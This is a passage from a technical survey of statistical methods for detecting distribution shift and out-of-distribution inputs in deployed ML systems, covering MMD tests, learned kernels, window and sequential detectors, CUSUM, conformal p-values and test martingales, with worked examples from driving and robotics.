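Earlier simulations had suggested that MMD worked well in high dimensions, but some of them shifted the mean in every dimension, which made the distributions easier to distinguish as d grew. Reddi and colleagues instead hold constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information separating the distributions, as d grows.

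The choice of γ also matters. Engineers often use the median distance between the pooled points, which gave the highest power in the Gaussian example. With Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, a larger value worked better. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, recommends matching γ to the spatial scale of the change. Across 26 measurements on text embeddings, the median best γ was 1.12 times that scale. To use this rule, an engineer would have to estimate the scale of the change, possibly before it has happened.

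### Learned deep kernels

Instead of choosing a reduction in advance, an engineer can train one for the two samples at hand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is a deep network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its features and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. The constant ε, between 0 and 1, ensures that MMD can still distinguish any two distributions if the network learns poor features.

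For n inputs per sample, the power of the test is approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, r is the alarm threshold for n times the estimated MMD², and σ measures the estimate's random variation when the distributions differ. For large n the first term dominates, so training maximises MMD²/σ. Maximising MMD² alone would reward a kernel that simply multiplied every similarity by a large number, which wouldn't improve the test.

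The method trains the kernel on part of the data and runs the permutation test on the rest. The table compares its power with that of other tests at the 0.05 level:

| Samples compared | Images in each test sample | Classifier accuracy | MMD, Gaussian kernel | MMD, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and generated digits | 200 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| MNIST and generated digits | 400 | 0.646 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
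| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.452 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection intended to match the CIFAR-10 test set. The result suggests that its images differ slightly from the originals, as MNIST's sixes do.

Liu and colleagues also show that the classifier test is nearly a special case of MMD. Let f(x) be positive when the classifier assigns x to the reference set. With a kernel equal to 1/4 when f(x) and f(y) are both positive and 0 otherwise, MMD equals |accuracy − ½|. This kernel ignores how confident the classifier is, which makes the statistic noisier. The training objective also affects the test's power. Across four problems, a Gaussian kernel on learned features had an average power of 0.581 when the network was trained as a classifier and 0.727 when it was trained to maximise MMD²/σ.

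A deep kernel is less convenient for continuous monitoring than a fixed classifier because it must be trained on examples from the new source. This training uses up part of each batch and must be repeated whenever the kind of change may be different. A deep kernel suits an occasional check on hundreds of images better than a window of 20.

### Newer tests

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks to remove noise, one on part of the reference set and the other on part of the batch. It then adds noise to each remaining input and compares how accurately the two networks restore it. If the reference set and the batch come from the same distribution, the average difference between the networks' errors should be about equal for reference and batch inputs, and a permutation test checks this.

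On simulated data in which only the correlation between two of ten dimensions had changed, with 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from each distribution, the best of this test's four versions had a power of 0.684, compared with 0.456 for the best existing test and 0.284 for a deep kernel. Across this problem and three image collections, the largest gain over the best existing test was 33 percentage points. But the best version varied with the data, so a user has to choose one without knowing which will work best, and one version did worse than existing tests on the smallest simulated samples.

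This test also gives every input its own score, which helps to identify the inputs responsible for an alarm. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, do this for a test that compares average feature vectors. With n and m inputs in the two samples, the statistic is

S = nm/(n + m) · ‖h̄_ref − h̄_batch‖²,

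where h̄ is a sample's average feature vector. An input's influence is the amount by which S falls when the user removes it. In one experiment, one sample contained 200 squares and the other contained 40 squares and 160 ellipses. Most ellipses had positive influence and most squares in the mixed sample had negative influence. Removing the most influential images raised the p-value, as it should if they were causing the difference.

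Large batches need a different null hypothesis, because almost any two real sources differ a little. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, test whether the distance d between two distributions exceeds a tolerance ε:

H₀: d(p, q) ≤ ε against Hₐ: d(p, q) > ε.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the threshold from a large-sample Gaussian approximation because a permutation test is no longer valid for this null hypothesis. Two distributions can differ and still satisfy it, so randomly exchanging inputs between them doesn't reproduce the conditions under which false alarms occur.

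They also adjust MMD, because two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD but not be equally easy to distinguish. For a Gaussian kernel, their distance is

MMD² / (4 − ‖μ_p‖² − ‖μ_q‖²),

where ‖μ_p‖² is the average similarity of two independent draws from p. If MMD² is 0.005, the distance is 0.0013 when both average similarities are 0.1 and 0.0023 when both are 0.9. The adjustment gives more weight to a difference between tightly concentrated distributions, which was easier to detect in their experiments. The user still has to choose ε, for example by measuring the distance between two datasets on which the model is known to work acceptably.

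### Group anomalies

Two-sample tests treat the reference inputs as one pool. When the normal data consist of groups that naturally differ, such as journeys by different cars, the aim may instead be to detect a new group that is unusual compared with the others. Chalapathy, Toth and Chawla (2018), in *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models*, distinguish groups whose members are individually abnormal from groups whose members look normal but have an abnormal distribution.

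They illustrate the harder case with groups of 1,536 points in two dimensions. The two coordinates have a correlation of 0.7 in the 500 normal groups and −0.7 in the 50 abnormal groups. Each coordinate has a variance of 0.2 in every group, so testing the coordinates separately cannot detect the reversal. The centres of the groups vary at random, so a single point is little evidence of which kind of group it came from.

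A sufficiently powerful two-sample test against the pooled data would reject even the normal groups, because each group has its own centre. A group detector instead summarises each group and learns how the summaries usually vary. For example, the one-class support measure machine represents each group by its kernel mean, the quantity that MMD compares, and draws a boundary around the normal groups. Chalapathy and colleagues use an autoencoder to construct a typical group and measure each group's distance from it.

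Such a detector needs many normal groups, because a thousand images from a single journey show how images vary within that journey but not how journeys differ from one another.

### Shifts that the reduction hides

Many different images reduce to the same numbers, so the reduction can hide a shift from the test. Suppose a car enters a country where its classifier mistakes the local signs for familiar ones, with its usual confidence and in the usual proportions. The softmax probabilities then have the same distribution as before, so no test on them can detect the change, however many images it uses. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is attacking the system.

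The choice of statistic can also hide a shift. A test that compares average feature vectors cannot detect a change that leaves the averages the same. Comparing more detailed statistics can fail too. Kaleche gives the example of a ring-shaped cloud of points and a filled disc that have the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments (averages of products of four coordinates), so a test that compares only these statistics cannot distinguish them.

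Running tests on several reductions, such as softmax probabilities and an untrained autoencoder, makes a shift less likely to go undetected. The Bonferroni correction must then cover every test, which raises the thresholds slightly.

Kaleche also designed changes to evade detection by the mean, the covariance, the distances to nearest neighbours and a fourth-order moment. None of these statistics detected the changes, but MMD with a suitable bandwidth did. The changes were not designed to evade MMD, so the experiment doesn't establish that MMD would withstand an attack aimed at it.

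## Choosing between single inputs and windows

Single-input and window detectors can start from the same scores. Pooling the scores in a window makes it easier to detect a small change that affects every input, but dilutes a large change that affects only one.

### A small shift and a rare outlier

Suppose ID scores are independent and follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that high scores indicate abnormal inputs. A single-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags any score above 1.645. The mean of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a test on the mean with the same false-alarm rate can use a threshold of 1.645/√n.

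Suppose a slightly dirty lens raises every score by 0.2. The single-input detector then flags 7% of inputs instead of 5%, a change that is hard to notice. With 100 inputs, the shift equals two standard deviations of the mean score, and the mean test detects it 64% of the time. With 400 inputs, the shift equals four standard deviations, and the test detects it 99% of the time.

If the lens is clean but one input in 100 shows an unknown object that raises its score by 6, the single-input detector almost always flags that input, along with about five of the 99 normal ones. The mean of the 100 scores rises by only 0.06, so the mean test raises an alarm 15% of the time. It would need about 3,000 inputs, including 30 unknown objects, to reach 95%. The same dilution contributed to the weak results in *Failing Loudly* when only 10% of the images changed.

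The comparison is not quite fair, because the 5% applies to each input in one case and to each window of 100 in the other. The table compares four ways of testing a whole window, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per window:

| Test on 100 scores | Every score rises by 0.2 | One score rises by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean above 0.16 | 64% | 15% |
| Ten or more scores above 1.645 | 21% | 6% |
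| Largest score above 3.28 | 10% | 99.7% |
| Mean above 0.20 or largest above 3.48 | At least 52% | At least 99.4% |

Counting single-input alarms works badly in both cases, because the count doesn't reflect how far each score lies from the threshold. The test in the last row splits the 5% between the mean and the largest score. This loses some power against the small shift and almost none against the outlier.

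### Both kinds on the same shifts

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) ran both kinds of detector on aerial photographs. They took the detectors from three open-source packages (Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD) and created shifts by switching from one image collection to another. A ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

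The single-input detectors had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. The window tests used 16, 32 or 64 images, and their results depended heavily on the statistic. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. Hellinger distance, which measures the overlap between two distributions, had a low detection rate.

A rough calculation suggests why 16 images can be enough to detect a shift when one is not. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 would correspond to shifts of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a single-input detector would flag 20% to 28% of the shifted images, while a test on the mean of 16 independent scores would detect the shift at least 94% of the time.

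Detection rates mean little without the rate of alarms on unshifted windows. Bar-Shalom and colleagues included both kinds of window in their ImageNet experiments, with shifts ranging from noise to attacked images. The table gives AUROCs for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones with a ResNet-50:

| Window test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
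| KS tests on softmax probabilities | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Coverage at ten thresholds | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first and last rows use the same single-input score, the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The coverage test sets ten confidence thresholds and calculates a lower limit on the share of ID images that should exceed each one. It then adds up how far the shares in the window fall below those limits. Comparing the distribution of scores at ten points evidently detects changes that the average misses. Even with 1,000 images, average entropy reached only 0.90, while the KS tests were almost perfect.

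One of their examples used a window of 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of natural OOD photographs. The usual share of these images exceeded the confidence threshold that about 90% of ID images exceed. The largest shortfall was at the threshold that about 40% of ID images exceed. A single-input detector set to flag the least confident tenth of ID images would therefore have raised no more alarms than usual, even though the window as a whole had clearly changed.

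### The time needed to fill a window

Almansour and Tonguz also found that processing time varied between methods and packages. Their latency figures exclude the time needed to collect the images, and that time can matter more in a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, windows of 16, 32 and 64 frames take about 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 seconds to fill. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels one metre per frame, so it covers 64 metres while the longest window fills.

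The computation can also be slow. With a reference set of one million images and a window of ten, Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 95 seconds for the KS tests and 0.0005 seconds for the coverage test, which stores only its thresholds and limits.

If windows don't overlap, a change will usually begin partway through one. The first window that contains only shifted frames then ends, on average, one and a half window lengths after the change. For 64-frame windows, that is 3.2 seconds, or 96 metres, although a large shift may trigger an alarm sooner. Seldon's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset*, a guide to Alibi-Detect, describes how to update the statistic after every input instead. This removes the wait for the next window to end, but the overlapping tests require specially calibrated thresholds.

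Filling a window with neighbouring frames may also add little evidence, because they show nearly the same scene. If the scores of consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with the gap between frames, the mean of 64 scores varies as much as the mean of about four independent ones. Taking frames further apart makes each one more informative, but the window takes longer to fill.

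In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) use only one image from each run of a robot. They argue that several unusual images from one run may provide no more evidence of a shift than a single image. Their monitor pairs each new image with an old one and trains a network to predict which is newer. Without a shift, the predictions are right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the accumulated evidence by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100.

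Reaching that level takes at least 13 runs, even if every guess is correct. In a flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway as evening fell, the alarm came after 14.5 runs on average, compared with 37 and 161 for two earlier methods. In a laboratory test of spacecraft docking, the team gradually covered the docking target with white strips. The monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. Luo and colleagues intend such alarms to guide later deployments, not to stop a robot during a run after a sudden rare event.

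A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a short detection delay. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the detector with the highest AUROC took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen on normal validation data, and many scores rose after the anomaly began but stayed below that threshold until late in the run. When the anomaly was a lag in the agent's observations, this detector had an AUROC of 0.70 and a delay of 323 steps, while another had an AUROC of 0.53 and a delay of 73 steps.

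### Choosing the window length

For a test on the mean, the necessary window length follows from the smallest shift that matters. If the shift is δ standard deviations, the test needs

n = ((z_α + z_β)/δ)²

independent inputs. Here z_α is the Gaussian quantile for the false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5%), and z_β is the one for the acceptable miss rate. With 5% for both, n is 11 for a shift of 1, 44 for a shift of 0.5 and 271 for a shift of 0.2. Halving the shift quadruples the window, so at 30 frames a second the wait grows from 0.4 to 9 seconds over this range, even if the frames are independent.

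Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, apply this kind of power analysis to a traffic-sign classifier and a driving simulator. They measure δ between the training and test sets, calculate how many inputs to collect, and set the initial alarm threshold from the distance between misclassified test images and the training data. The number of inputs and the threshold both depend on data available during development. A later shift smaller than the measured δ would need a longer window.

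A longer window can be less sensitive to a brief disturbance. Suppose frames are independent and glare raises the scores of 20 consecutive frames by 1. A window that covers exactly those 20 frames detects the glare 99.8% of the time, but a window of 400 frames that includes them detects it only 26% of the time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which small windows suit sudden changes and may miss gradual ones. Adaptive methods such as ADWIN avoid a fixed length. ADWIN lengthens its window while the data look stable and drops the older part when the averages of the older and newer parts differ too much.

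Another option is to accumulate evidence with no window at all. The classical method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, write as

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[g(xₜ)/f(xₜ)]).

Here f is the density of the scores before the change and g the density after it. The sum starts at zero and tends to return there until the change. For Gaussian scores and an expected shift of 1, an input with score x adds x − 0.5 to the sum. With an alarm threshold of 5, a shift of 1 causes an alarm after about ten inputs on average, and a single score of 6 causes one immediately. Before the change, false alarms occur about once in 940 inputs.

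CUSUM still requires a guess about the size of the shift. With the same settings, a shift of 0.2 takes about 200 inputs to trigger an alarm. Assuming a smaller shift would make CUSUM more sensitive to small shifts but slower to react to large ones.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, combine CUSUM with short windows so that the user needn't specify g. They monitor the errors of a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles, which can be calculated once the true paths are known. For each block of 50 errors, they compute the MMD between its pairs of consecutive errors and the pairs expected from ID data, subtract a small constant, and add the result to a running sum. They chose 50 from lengths of 25 to 100 because shorter blocks gave noisier values and longer ones delayed the alarm.

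On three driving datasets with slightly altered vehicle paths, this method had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for the better of two methods that judged each error separately. At similar false-alarm rates, its detection delay was 15% to 35% shorter than that of the best other sequential method.

### Combined designs

The simplest way to combine the two detectors is to run them in parallel and respond differently to their alarms. The system can reject one prediction after a single-input alarm, and slow down or call for an inspection after a window alarm. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes software that already provides both kinds of detector.

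The detectors can also work in sequence. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes designs in which a fast but imprecise detector triggers a slower, more precise test. The precise test then runs only occasionally, but it cannot catch a shift that the first detector missed. Similarly, the monitor that Farhad and colleagues build on can request more inputs before acting if the distance is only slightly above the threshold.

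A closer combination turns each input's score into a p-value and accumulates the p-values over a window. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate the p-value of a camera frame as the share of held-out normal frames with an equal or more abnormal score. Using these p-values one at a time can cause too many false alarms, so they combine N of them into

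M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

The integral averages over different values of ε, so the user needn't choose one. M grows when many p-values are small. One p-value of 0.05 gives M = 1.8, but ten in a row give about 2,100. Ten p-values of 0.5 give M = 0.2.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the approach on a simulated emergency-braking system, in which heavy rain could make a network misjudge the distance to an obstacle and cause a collision. The detector raised very few false alarms and responded within a second. One version generates several similar images from each frame and calculates a p-value for each image. This makes the score more stable without requiring more frames, but the generated images all come from a single view of the scene.

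Accumulating p-values over a window suppresses isolated alarms, whether they are false or true. If one frame in a window of ten has a p-value of 0.001 and the other nine have 0.5, M is only 0.7. This suppression does little harm in the braking test because rain lasts for many frames. A system that must react to a single strange frame needs a separate threshold on the individual p-values.

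## Thresholds and false alarms in continuous operation

A detector that checks a camera's output at 30 frames a second makes about 2.6 million decisions a day. Even a false-alarm rate that looks small on a benchmark can then produce enough false alarms to make the real ones hard to find.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers rarely have a sample of the abnormal inputs their system will meet, so they usually set the threshold from normal data alone. They score held-out normal images and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This controls the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown, because measuring misses requires OOD data, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out.

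At 30 frames a second, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs and rejects the other 5% raises 1.5 false alarms every second, or 5,400 an hour. Reducing that to one an hour requires a false alarm rate of 1 in 108,000. Setting such a threshold reliably takes far more than 108,000 held-out normal frames, since a set of that size would contain only about one frame that scores above the threshold.

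The held-out images must also resemble the normal images that the system will receive. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate. Across 96 combinations of networks and datasets, the actual rate on new in-distribution data averaged 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave a rate of 10.0%. The spread of the features differed between the training and test data, so correcting only the features' averages did not help.

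### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of abnormal frames while flagging 5% of normal ones. In a million frames, it flags 950 of the 1,000 abnormal frames and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal ones. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of inputs that are abnormal, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be real. For an ensemble with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, the figure would be 13%.

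With a stricter threshold, a larger share of alarms are real, but the detector misses more abnormal inputs. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and abnormal scores have the same spread but a mean of 3.29. A threshold of 1.645 then gives the 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the example above. Raising it to 3.09 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, and 37% of alarms are real, but the detector catches only 58% of abnormal frames. If 90% of alarms must be real, it can catch only about 22%. This detector has an AUROC of 0.99, so even detectors with excellent benchmark results can face this tradeoff.

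Computer security has faced the same difficulty for decades. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) cited Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate, and found that most machine-learning detectors still had rates of around 1 in 100.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual an input's score is compared with held-out normal scores. With n held-out images X₁ to Xₙ, and high scores for abnormal inputs, it is

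p(x) = (1 + number of held-out images with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 held-out images score at least as high as the new one, the new image's p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α.

This guarantee requires the held-out images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if their order changes. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of being among the top 1%. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, but with an uninformative one the detector flags OOD inputs no more often than normal ones.

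The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out images, so the false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that for continuous scores this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 100 held-out images and α = 0.1, the rate exceeds 15% for about one set in 18. Its relative standard deviation is roughly 1/√(nα), so keeping that to 10% at α = 0.001 requires about 100,000 held-out images.

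An engineer who needs more certainty can use a stricter rule, though this makes the detector less sensitive. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to be valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets. With 1,000 images and a share of 90%, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) instead uses the Beta distribution to find a lower cutoff for the p-values.

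### Testing many inputs at once

When someone screens a whole archive of images, the most useful quantity is often the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

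For example, suppose ten images have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.038 and six values above 0.2, and α is 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the fourth is below its own, so the procedure flags all four images. A Bonferroni correction would use 0.01 for every image and flag only the first.

Conformal p-values are not independent, because they are all computed from the same held-out images. If those images happen to have low outlier scores, every new p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over held-out sets. But Fisher's method, which adds up −2 log p to test whether a batch contains any outliers, raises too many false alarms. With three times as many test images as held-out ones, its false-alarm rate approaches 20.5%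 instead of 5% as both sets grow.

The procedure also needs a large held-out set. At α = 0.1, it flags a single outlier among 1,000 images only if the outlier's p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 held-out images.

### Repeated tests on a stream

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values at once, but a monitor on a vehicle has to decide as the data arrive. Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. The chance of at least one is 64% over 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and 99% over 90. The Bonferroni correction could prevent this only if the engineer knew in advance how many tests there would be.

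Sequential methods offer one of two guarantees. The weaker sets a minimum for the average number of inputs before a false alarm, called the average run length. The stronger limits the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

CUSUM normally comes with the weaker guarantee. The version in *OOD-RL-Bench* needs no model of the data after the change:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

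Here eₜ is the score at time t and ν is its normal average. The slack k is the amount by which a score must exceed ν before the sum grows. This table follows seven scores with ν = 0, k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 5:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Score minus slack | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
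| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The seventh input triggers an alarm even though no single score is extreme. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative prevents a long normal period from driving it far below zero, which would hide a later change.

With these settings and independent Gaussian scores, the detector raises one false alarm per 940 inputs, or one every 31 seconds at 30 frames a second. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9.7 increases the time between false alarms to about an hour. The average delay in detecting a shift of 1 only doubles, to about 20 inputs, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

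### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale can provide the stronger guarantee. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each input, the method goes through these steps:

1. It chooses a bet ε from −1, 0 and 1, using only earlier p-values. A negative ε is a bet that the next p-value will be small.
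2. It computes the conformal p-value p of the new input.
3. It multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
4. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α.

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

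By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. Suppose α = 0.01 and the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. If the gambler reached 100 more than 1% of the time, the average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets. The limit of α covers the monitor's whole life, so checking after every input does not increase it. If a shift reduces every p-value to 0.05, the wealth grows from 1 to 100 in 13 inputs.

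Real shifts seldom begin at the start of monitoring, and betting during the normal period before a shift loses money. After 1,000 normal inputs, a gambler who always chose ε = −1 would typically have about 10⁻²⁰ of the initial wealth left. If wealth then grew by a factor of 1.45 per input after a shift, recovering the initial amount would take another 122 inputs.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers who each start betting at a different time, so one of them starts just after the shift with its share intact. In tests on simulated data and corrupted ImageNet photographs, where the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and Liu and colleagues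 proved that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this.

A standard martingale ranks each score among all those seen so far, so after a shift the new scores join the reference set and begin to look normal. Liu and colleagues keep the reference set fixed. Random errors in that set could then make the wealth grow without any shift, so the method slightly reduces the payoff of every bet. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence that the reduction is large enough, a simple version of it cancels the gain unless the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. For Gaussian scores, the wealth would then have no tendency to grow after a shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations, however long the monitor ran.

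Prinster and colleagues measured how much the stronger guarantee delays detection. They changed the relationship between inputs and labels in three tabular datasets and counted the inputs before an alarm. The martingale had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the restarting version had an average run length of at least 20,000 inputs.

| Data | Martingale | Restarting version | Tracking errors directly |
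|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 102 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 156 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 |

The stronger guarantee required only 14 to 34 extra inputs. That may well be worthwhile for a camera, which produces 20,000 frames in only 11 minutes. The last column shows results for an older test that has the same 1% limit and tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range.

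### The emergency-braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos combined several of these methods in their braking simulation. A car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, and its camera captured 20 frames a second. In 108 of the 200 runs the rain stayed within the range used in training, and in the other 92 it became heavier than that.

The version that generates several images from each frame added the logarithm of its martingale, minus a slack, to a CUSUM. The other calculated the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames. These are some of the results:

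| Version | False alarms in 108 runs | Missed shifts in 92 runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten generated images, CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s |
| Window of 10 frames | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Window of 20 frames | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |
| Window of 20 frames, lower threshold | 1 | 0 | 0.60 s |

A car at 95 km/h travels about 18 metres in 0.66 seconds. The delay is measured from the moment the rain exceeded the training range, which was before it reached its heaviest.

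The false-alarm results are limited evidence that the detector rarely raises false alarms. The one normal run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If that is typical, the 108 runs add up to only 13 minutes of driving, and a detector that raised a false alarm every four minutes would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that gave a short delay, but do not report testing the chosen values on separate runs.

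Delay can also arise before the statistical test begins. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) describes a monitor that first extracts the edges in each image. It detected changes in the shape of an object within about two frames on average, but it took 7 frames to detect a gradually appearing line in larger images and 13 in smaller ones, because the edge detector did not respond to the line until then.

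### Why neighbouring frames cause trouble

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame closely resembles the one before it and shuffling them would produce a very different sequence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes this dependence from distribution shift and explains that either one breaks exchangeability. A martingale can therefore raise an alarm because of dependence alone.

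Suppose a normal but unusual road sign gives a frame a p-value of 0.03. The sign stays in view, so the next 14 frames have about the same p-value. With ε = −1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.47¹⁵, or 323, enough to pass a threshold of 100. Cai and Koutsoukos saw a similar effect when a speed-limit sign temporarily raised their martingale during a normal run.

Dependence between frames does not change the average share of normal frames that a fixed threshold flags, but it bunches the false alarms together. Instead of 1.5 false alarms every second, there may be 45 in a row every 30 seconds. Dependence also makes held-out data less informative, as it does the frames in a window. With the same correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the mean of 10,000 consecutive scores is only as precise as the mean of about 530 independent ones.

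Cai and Koutsoukos use a short sliding window, assuming that frames within it differ mainly by random noise. The short window limits how far the martingale can grow, but they acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate.

A more reliable approach is to treat each complete run as one data point. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, finds the largest deviation in each normal run and sets its threshold from those maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, about a fraction α of normal runs will then trigger an alarm at some point, however strongly the frames within a run depend on one another. Collecting enough runs is difficult, and with a few tens of them, *Robot-WATCHDOG* treats α as only a rough guide to the false alarm rate.

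Another solution is to change the null hypothesis. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor a network that follows an object through a video. Each frame gets a quality value Mₜ between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the expected quality, given everything seen so far, never falls below a tolerance c. The accumulated evidence is

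Xₜ = (1 + λ₁(c − M₁)) × … × (1 + λₜ(c − Mₜ)),

where each bet λ depends only on earlier frames. Under the null hypothesis, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. That is all Ville's inequality requires, so the frames can be as similar as they like. With c = 0.5 and λ = 1, a quality of 0.2 multiplies the evidence by 1.3, and 12 such frames, or 0.4 seconds of video, are enough for an alarm at α = 0.05.

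Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested this on 50 videos from each of four collections, most of them recorded at 30 frames a second, and found few false alarms and short delays. But the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the quality value reflects how well the tracker is following its target. Without labels, that value comes from the tracker's own confidence, which can stay high after the tracker has started following the wrong object.

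### Separating harmful drift from benign drift

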